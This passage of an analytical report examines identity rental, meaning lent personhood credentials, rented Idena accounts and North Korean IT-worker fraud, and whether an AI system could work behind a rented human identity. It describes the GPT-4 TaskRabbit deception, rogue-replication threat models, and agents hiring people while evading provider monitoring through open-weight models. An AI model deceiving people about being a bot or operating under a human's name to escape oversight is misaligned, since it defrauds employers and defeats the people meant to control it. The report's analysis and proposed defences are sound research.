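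The limit also applies to each website separately, so one lender could still get jobs at several companies, as Vong did. Anonymous credentials would make these multiple jobs harder to discover, because they are designed to prevent organisations from comparing records. An employer has to know a worker's legal name, so it could not rely on a personhood credential alone.

Researchers are still working on the mathematics behind personhood credentials. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) includes them in a formal framework. Better cryptography can make a credential harder to forge or trace, but it does not stop the holder from lending it.

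### Sales of World IDs

World ID is a credential for people who have let a device called an Orb scan their irises. The company behind it, then called Worldcoin, promised free cryptocurrency to people who signed up. Before the currency launched, The Block reported signs of a black market.

According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Founder’s Worldcoin Reportedly Perpetuates Black Market for Iris Data*, the Chinese news outlet BlockBeats reported in May 2023 that people in China, where Worldcoin did not operate, were buying iris data from Cambodia, Kenya and elsewhere for as little as $30. Worldcoin replied that the sellers were passing on verified World IDs, not iris scans. It put the problem at "a few hundred instances" and said it was changing its sign-up codes to reduce abuse and working on a new way for people to recover their IDs.

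If the company was right about what people were selling, a more accurate scanner would not have helped. The Orb may have scanned a real, unique person every time, and the buyer still ended up with the ID.

The size of the market is unclear. A few hundred cases would be well under 0.1% of the 1.7 million sign-ups at the time, but the company could count only the cases it had detected. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* noted that BlockBeats had not established whether the scans on offer were genuine or whether anyone had used them successfully, so the $30 is only a reported asking price. If that price was accurate, 1,000 credentials would have cost $30,000, although the price would probably have risen as willing sellers ran out.

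DL News covered a Singapore police investigation into people suspected of trading Worldcoin accounts. A spokesperson said that those people had no connection to Worldcoin and that the police were not investigating the company. Since the project shortened its name to World, the cryptocurrency investigator ZachXBT has again accused it of creating a black market in verified accounts, according to EtherWorld's *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT Exposes Project*. This allegation doesn't provide a better estimate of how many accounts people have sold.

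*Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) examines two possible remedies described in World's documents. One is a face check on the owner's phone. The company concedes in its white paper that it can't be certain the phone is running the right software or that the camera image is genuine, because the user controls the device. The other is to let people return to an Orb and have their ID reissued, so that sellers could take back IDs they had sold. As far as the researchers knew, World had not introduced reissuing by December 2023, seven months after the first reports of resale.

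### What happened on Idena

Ohlhaver and colleagues mainly studied Idena, a smaller network that made its accounts very difficult to sell. Two of the researchers had an interest in the results, since Nikulin co-founded Idena and Berman owns some of its currency, but the findings were unflattering to the network.

Idena launched in August 2019 and aimed to give each person one account, one vote and an equal reward. To keep an account, its owner had to pass a test every one to three weeks by solving six picture puzzles within two minutes. Everyone took the test at the same time, so the researchers think hardly anyone could maintain more than one account.

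The network also locked 20% of each account's earnings, and withdrawing that money destroyed the account's verified status. A seller could keep a copy of the key, take the buyer's payment, and then withdraw the locked money, so people had good reason not to buy accounts. Older accounts were riskier to buy because they held more locked money.

These measures discouraged account sales, but operators switched to renting accounts. They controlled the keys and paid people to come back for every test. In December 2020, one Russian operator said he had found more than 500 people willing to do this. An Indonesian operator later had more than 1,400 paid accounts.

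By May 2022, twenty-three operators controlled at least 40% of the accounts and the distribution of about 48% of the rewards. Three of them controlled about 19% of the accounts. An account typically earned between $2 and $14 per round for no more than half an hour's work. The researchers estimated that operators who paid typical wages in Russia or Indonesia could keep roughly $4 to $55 for every hour a participant worked.

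The evidence that operators controlled the accounts is strong. The researchers examined all 31 groups that had ever had more than 100 accounts, and found accounts in the same group acting simultaneously and sending their money to the operator. Because some groups were financially linked, the researchers counted 23 operators behind the 31 groups. There could be more operators, since the researchers did not analyse another 84 groups of 15 to 100 accounts.

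What the participants had agreed to is much less certain, and some were closer to victims of identity theft than to lenders. The researchers call most of them "puppets", people who did not know about their keys or did not understand why the keys mattered. They base this partly on operators' messages and partly on the lack of complaints and legal disputes, but people who were content with a small cash payment would not have complained either. One Egyptian operator's video showed children taking part, and the researchers could not tell whether anyone had paid them or whether they thought it was a game.

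Idena's limit per person worked in the sense that operators could not create thousands of accounts on their own and had to recruit thousands of people. They could afford to because each person's time cost so little. A limit does make credentials scarce, as Adler and colleagues argue, but scarcity doesn't make them expensive if many people will lend theirs for a few dollars.

Idena added notices to its puzzles to warn participants, but they had little effect. In March 2021 it began letting accounts join openly declared groups, whose operators could handle the technical work without having the members' keys. The 31 largest groups all still showed signs that their operators had their members' keys.

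The declared groups did let Idena make one useful change, which was to give each group a single vote, however many accounts it contained. By May 2022, groups with more than 15 accounts had 61% of all accounts but only about 2.4% of the votes. Operators accepted this because running one computer for a whole group was cheaper than running one for every account, and they still collected a reward for each member. An operator could regain the votes by splitting up a group, but only after three rounds, which gave everyone else time to react.

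## Whether an AI system could operate behind a rented identity

Idena's operators needed their participants for about half an hour at each test and could handle the rest themselves. A rented job divides in much the same way. The lender appears for identity checks, and another party, not necessarily human, does the work.

The argument that an AI system could take the renter's place has four steps:

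1. Identity checks examine the lender, and a willing lender passes them.
2. The lender seldom verifies who the renter is.
3. Most of the remaining work is digital.
4. The lender can forward the pay.

Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong's repeated hires support the claim about identity checks. The other three claims need more testing, and all four must be true of the same identity at the same time.

The argument is about one job or one account and doesn't specify who decides to rent the identity. A person could rent it and give the work to an AI system, or an AI system could look for a lender itself, with or without its owner's approval. The evidence for the first arrangement is much stronger.

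### Replacing the worker unseen

Employers already pay for work done by people they don't know about. The FBI reported in October 2026 that North Koreans increasingly get jobs at Western companies and then hire freelancers, usually in Pakistan, India, Nigeria or a neighbouring country, to complete the assignments. It warned that victims may find it hard to tell that North Korea is involved because there are so many third parties. The FBI's notice doesn't cover how long these jobs last or how often employers detect a change in the work.

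Some teams also have one person do the talking while others program. For *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations*, McKenzie (2026) persuaded members of a North Korean cell to invite him into their online workspaces, then followed a new recruit called Jasmine. She was a "caller", chosen for her spoken English to attend interviews and client meetings. She had no technical skills and had never done a job interview, but within days the cell had booked her to meet a client's chief executive. Operatives already working for that client did the technical work.

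That is one investigator's account of one cell, but it fits the Vong case, in which the company's two screenshots apparently showed different men. In either arrangement, an AI system could replace the programmers without changing the face the client sees.

### What the workers already use AI for

North Korean workers already have AI do much of their programming. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes many accounts whose users relied on the company's AI model, Claude, to fraudulently get and keep jobs. They used it to invent careers, tailor résumés, practise for interviews and get help during coding tests. Once hired, they used it to write code, respond to reviewers and communicate with colleagues. About 80% of the use was consistent with already having a job.

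Various kinds of programming made up 90% of the activity, and interview preparation made up the other 10%. Anthropic concluded that these users could not write code, fix faults or communicate professionally without help. Its reconstructed examples include users asking how to use Outlook and what a smiley face means.

If Anthropic is right, Claude supplied most of the technical skill, while the human chose the tasks and passed on the results. But Anthropic could see only what people typed into Claude. Competent developers also ask AI simple questions, and they don't need to ask about what they already know. Anthropic also relied on public reporting for its statement that the workers had kept jobs at Fortune 500 companies. The three developers in Eldritch and García's recordings also depended heavily on AI for basic questions, which gives some independent support to Anthropic's account of Claude's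 role.

Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (March 2026) reports similar behaviour in a group of North Korean workers that Microsoft calls Jasper Sleet. They used AI to extract the required skills from job advertisements and voice-changing software to hide their accents in interviews. Microsoft also saw deceptive users rely on AI to keep the same tone across emails, chats and documents. This makes it easier for several people, or a person and a program, to write under one name.

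Microsoft found that people still chose the objectives and targets. It had seen some early experiments with AI agents (systems that plan and carry out a series of steps), but unreliability and the risk of exposure limited their use. Microsoft (2026) also wrote in April, about attackers in general, that a human was typically still involved.

The workers' use of AI then increased, according to Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026), published on 29 October. IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026) summarises the results. Microsoft placed Jasper Sleet and two other groups at the top of a four-stage scale for using AI throughout their work, but still judged the operations to be under human direction. The scale measures how widely a group uses AI, so a group can reach the top while people make all the important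 decisions.

Mascellino (2026), in *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms*, reports that the cell Nisos infiltrated used AI in interviews and a laptop farm in the United States. A person who has someone to lend an identity, someone to host the laptop and an AI system therefore already has most of what is needed for it to operate behind a rented identity. The remaining uncertainty is how much that person still has to do.

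### Can AI do the job?

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) is the best public measure of AI's ability to do paid remote work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a success rate of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, more than 16 times as high (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*).

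An AI agent's score on freelance projects doesn't show whether it could hold a job. A freelance project comes with instructions and files, and ends when the agent hands in the result. An employee has to work out what a manager wants, remember why the team made a decision last month, and fix mistakes that other people find. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required working with the client or as part of a team, although such collaboration is a large part of most jobs.

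An employee also has to succeed repeatedly. If a new developer must complete five projects to pass a trial period, the chance of completing all five depends on more than the average score.

| Assumption | Chance of completing all five |
|---|---|
| 41.3% chance on each project, independent of the others | 1.2% |
| The same, but with a second independent attempt at each | 12% |
| 90% chance on each project, independent of the others | 59% |
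| The AI always succeeds at 41.3% of job types and always fails at the rest, and this job is one it can do | 100% |

The last row is extreme, but it shows why the average can mislead in either direction. The index covers work such as design, video and architecture as well as software. An AI system that is good at programming but poor at animation could have a modest overall score, and someone renting an identity can choose to apply only for programming jobs.

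Employers may also accept work that falls short of the index's standard, which is a professional's finished work. Managers routinely send work back for changes. Anthropic's North Korean users apparently kept their jobs in 2025, when the best agents scored very low on the index. But they had people to catch some of the mistakes, and nobody has published a comparable record for an AI system working without a person.

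AI can therefore do much of the technical work in some remote jobs. It is less clear whether it could keep one for months without a person correcting it. But the renter in the earlier wage example made a profit after one month, so the AI would not have to keep the job as long as a good employee would.

### Whether the lender would notice

As Vong's case showed, a lender may know very little about the renter. The FBI says North Korean workers routinely invent elaborate stories, create fake companies and produce official-looking documents to make their requests believable. A lender who doesn't investigate can judge the renter only by messages, payments and perhaps a voice. An AI system can produce messages and a voice, so the lender might have no reason to suspect that the renter is one.

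OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) describes an early test by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose testing team later became METR. The model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker helped. The test showed that a worker might accept a simple explanation, but it was weak evidence that the model could act independently, because the researchers had set up the task and one of them operated the web browser for the model.

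AI agents can now hire people through RentAHuman, a website built for the purpose. It opened in February 2026 and, by its own count, had 539,000 registered workers within two weeks. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected all 303 job postings publicly visible on 20 February.

Of these, 99 had come through programmatic channels, which let software post a job without anyone filling in a web page. This does not prove that an AI system decided to post, because a person can write a program that posts jobs or approve each posting that an agent drafts. Software can also operate an ordinary web page, so the 99 may leave out some automated postings. Mehta and Deshkumar therefore treat 99 as a minimum for automated posting, but it isn't a count of autonomous agents.

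Some accounts clearly used automation. One posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart. Another system told workers to send their results to an address that works only on the computer running the program, which would make no sense as an instruction from one person to another.

The site's data labelled the poster as "human" on 300 of the 303 postings, including all 99 that had come through programmatic channels, so workers could not tell which ones those were. This is direct evidence that someone can apply for a job without knowing whether a person is offering it, although these applicants may not have cared.

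Four postings sought identity proxies, people who would represent someone else's professional identity. The median price was $60 an hour. In the most explicit case, the poster wanted a native English speaker to handle every interview stage and then daily conversations with the team, for an estimated 30 hours. A related posting attracted 72 applications.

The study's threat analysis attributes the identity-proxy postings to people using the web interface. This attribution is uncertain because, according to a later passage, this kind of posting appeared in both web and programmatic channels. Neither passage shows that an AI system was looking for an identity on its own initiative.

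Elsewhere, Mehta and Deshkumar found examples that more strongly suggest agents hiring people on their own. An account called "Cursor Agent", apparently connected to a programming tool, posted seven software and design tasks, perhaps without the developer's knowledge. Another agent arranged a delivery in Barcelona. The researchers could not rule out a person behind either account, and neither account was trying to use the worker's name.

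RentAHuman's postings are also a poor guide to completed work, because very few of the advertised places had gone to a worker. The study gives an overall fill rate of 0.8%, although its separate count of 295 filled places out of 12,049 would make the rate 2.4%. Like the shops selling verified accounts, the postings are better evidence of demand than of completed transactions.

### Tests of AI on identity checks

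An AI system that can't pass an identity check alone might still operate under the identity of a lender who can. This limits what we can learn from existing tests.

*RepliBench* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested whether AI agents had the skills to copy themselves and keep running without human help, including obtaining money and computing power and copying a model's files. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time on 15 of 20 groups of tasks when given ten attempts. The models struggled with KYC checks.

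That result predates the rise in the Remote Labor Index from 2.5% to 41.3%. It also measured whether an agent could pass a check without a cooperative human, an obstacle that a willing lender removes. A more relevant test would measure whether an agent could find a lender, keep that person's cooperation for several months, and get paid. Volunteers could play the lender and the employer, so that nobody would have to deceive a real company.

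*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), by METR, a group that studies the abilities of AI agents, considers a more extreme scenario in which copies of an AI system run outside anyone's control, earn money and buy computing power to make more copies. METR found no decisive barrier to such agents reaching a large scale. Rented identities could help the agents get jobs and accounts, but the agents would then depend on the people renting out their identities, any of whom could stop cooperating.

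### Whether the pay can reach software

If a person rents the identity and uses AI to do the work, getting paid is no harder than in the existing schemes. The lender sends the money to that person, so the AI system doesn't need an account.

An AI system acting independently would need some way to control the money. It could not simply open a bank account, because in conventional finance a software agent has to get through account opening, KYC checks and decisions about who is liable, as Gong (2026) points out in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*. Software can, however, control a cryptocurrency wallet without a named account holder. In principle, the person lending their identity could receive a salary in a bank account and forward part of it to such a wallet.

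Payment systems designed for AI agents don't yet do much more than this. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) surveyed them and found that most of the standards were drafts, proposals or limited deployments in early 2026, although one from Stripe and Tempo was already live. These systems mainly help agents pay one another or buy things like data and computing power, while an employer's payroll department still pays a person or a company.

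The money therefore passes through someone who can keep it, so nobody can guarantee that it will be forwarded. The lender may gain more by keeping a month's pay than by cooperating, whether the renter is a human or an AI system. An AI system has even less chance than a human of recovering stolen wages, since it can't go to court in its own name.

### Start-up money, faces and unreliable lenders

An AI system needs money before it can rent anything. Krook (2026) notes in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that an agent hiring people through an ordinary labour platform needs a user's card details or login. This is a strong objection to the idea that an AI system could start from nothing, but a much weaker one if a person has already given the agent a budget. The sum needed may be small, and on the figures in the wage example, one successful month could pay for several more identities.

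Employers may also want to see the worker's face at short notice. The lender can answer an identity check, but may be asleep, at another job or unable to explain the code. A caller like Jasmine could attend the meetings instead. At RentAHuman's median rate of $60 an hour, half an hour on each of 21 working days would cost $630 a month, or about 8% of an $8,000 wage, which would not by itself make the arrangement unprofitable.

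Comparing faces across meetings and identity checks could still expose the caller. Microsoft has seen deceptive applicants use altered video and voices, which might hide a change of person from a colleague who isn't looking for one. These alterations would not help with a urine test or with collecting a laptop in person.

Lenders can also change their minds. A lender who becomes frightened can switch off the laptop or confess, and one missed face check could end the job. Nobody has published evidence on how lenders would react to working with an AI system. Some might be more willing to work with one than with a stranger who could threaten them, while others might stop as soon as they realised it was an AI.

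The lender may also doubt that the renter will pay. One of the RentAHuman researchers followed an Instagram page for a posted task and submitted proof, but the poster never accepted the application or paid. Of the 37 postings marked as completed, 35 had no filled places. Such experiences could lead people to demand payment in advance, which would raise the cost of getting started.

A renter who depends on one lender is especially vulnerable to these problems. But AI could let renters pay lenders more. In the wage example, the renter could give the lender half the wages and still expect $17,500 per job. A human renter has to live on that money or pay someone else to do the work. The operator of an AI system pays only its running costs, so they could afford to offer lenders a generous share and still make a profit. As AI becomes cheaper, the shortage of willing lenders may matter more than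 the shortage of skilled workers.

### Whether model providers would stop it

The company running an AI model can see requests that an employer can't, such as one to invent a career or answer an interview question under another name. These may reveal the deception before anyone has applied for a job. Anthropic banned the North Korean workers' accounts after following up public reports and information from other companies. In a separate case, its automated systems blocked a North Korean group's accounts before they sent any requests. Microsoft has disrupted thousands of accounts connected to fraudulent IT workers.

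Most of the daily work is harder to recognise. Microsoft gives the example of someone asking for help with an email, which honest employees do all the time. The AI provider can see the request but may not know whose name will appear on the reply, while the employer sees the name but not the conversation. Either could miss a case that would be obvious to someone with both sets of records.

A renter can also use an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run on their own computers. Monitoring is a serious obstacle on a provider's own service, but a much smaller one here because the model's developer doesn't see the requests. Open-weight models tend to be less capable than the best commercial ones, but a particular job may not require the best.

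Marketplaces where agents look for human help could do some of the monitoring instead. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules for spotting abusive postings, such as requests for confidentiality combined with impersonation. The rules flagged 52 postings, only one of them wrongly. But the researchers wrote the rules after reading those same postings, so the rules would probably perform worse on new ones, especially once people learned which words to avoid. They would still help a site that checks nothing.

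### The state behind the North Korean record

The North Korean cases may make renting an identity look easier than it is. The workers have managers, training, document suppliers and colleagues who can take over when someone fails. The FBI says no other country has devoted comparable national resources and talent to this kind of fraud.

A lone AI system has none of this support. North Korea can lose a lender, a laptop and a job and continue working under dozens of other names. The Nisos cell needed about 2,200 applications for each job offer, so even a capable renter can expect many failures. AI can write applications with little effort, but sending thousands of them under one name could attract attention, and a lender may lose patience.

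The objection is strongest against the claim that AI systems could quickly fill jobs on the scale that North Korea does. It is weaker against an AI system using a single rented identity, because an individual can buy some of what North Korea had to organise. Couriers in Paris rent accounts without a state behind them, and Didenko's customers could get an account, a payment service and a hosted computer from one business.

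Anthropic argues that AI also reduces the need for the long training that North Korean workers used to receive. If so, anyone who can use the same models now has part of the state's advantage. The managers who recruit lenders, settle disputes and find replacements may be harder to replace with AI. They deal with frightened or dishonest people as well as software, and tests of coding ability are weak evidence of how well AI would do that.

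### Who would be responsible

The lender could still be guilty of fraud if an AI system did the work. A person who shows an employer a passport for a job they don't intend to do tells the same lie whether a person or an AI system does the job. The charge might have to change, however, because the facilitators were mostly convicted of conspiracy, which requires at least two people. If no person was directing the AI system, prosecutors might have to charge the lender with wire fraud itself.

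Krook is more concerned about cases where nobody has the required intent. A person might give an agent a lawful goal, the agent might choose an illegal way to reach it, and the people it hires might think they are running ordinary errands. An AI system can't legally have criminal intent. Krook proposes making users and hired workers strictly liable for commonly known risks, so prosecutors would not have to prove intent.

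Strict liability would give users a reason to supervise their agents, but it could be harsh on hired workers. Someone who receives a parcel for a stranger may have no practical way to find out what it is for. Fraud law already deals fairly well with people who lend their identities and knowingly deceive an employer.

### Agents with declared authority

A person who wants an AI system to work or make payments for them can lawfully declare the system, say what it may do, and accept responsibility for it, instead of hiding it behind someone else's name. Gong proposes checks of this kind for finance, called "Know Your Agent", but employers and freelance platforms could use them too.

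| Check | What a declared agent's owner provides | What an employer gets with a rented identity |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A lasting identifier, the operator's name and the legal person behind it | A real name that belongs to someone else |
| Capability | The model, its tools and the limits found in testing | A résumé that may describe nobody |
| Authority | What the agent may do, what it may spend and how to withdraw permission | A login that the lender has passed on |
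| Provenance | Records connecting an action to the instructions and data behind it | Work without a reliable record of who did it |
| Recourse | Someone who can stop the agent and put things right | A lender who may not know what happened |

Gong distinguishes between what an agent can do and what it is permitted to do. A rented identity blurs this distinction because anyone with the lender's login gets all the lender's permissions. A client could let a declared agent edit code but require a person to approve any change to the live system. Gong similarly recommends letting small, familiar payments go through automatically and requiring a person's approval for unusual ones.

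Declaring an agent also resolves the case of a freelancer who uses AI to do most of the work on their own account, which can look like identity rental. It isn't rental if the freelancer directs the agent and remains responsible for the result. The client may still have a rule against using AI or sharing confidential data with it, so the freelancer should tell the client. It becomes rental when somebody else controls the agent and the freelancer supplies only the name.

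A register of agents would not be enough to make these declarations trustworthy. Gong cites research on one blockchain-based registry which found that many entries were placeholders with no active agent behind them. An identifier is useful only if someone has checked the operator, and, as with any other such check, a willing person could lend their name as the agent's responsible owner. The lender would at least have accepted responsibility openly, which would make it harder to claim later that they had misunderstood.

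The larger problem is that Know Your Agent checks only the agents that people declare. Someone who can earn a developer's salary by presenting an AI system as a person may not want to declare it and charge software prices for the same work. Many employers and platforms also accept only human applicants. Rented names will remain worth paying for unless declared agents can get enough well-paid work or employers get better at finding undeclared ones.
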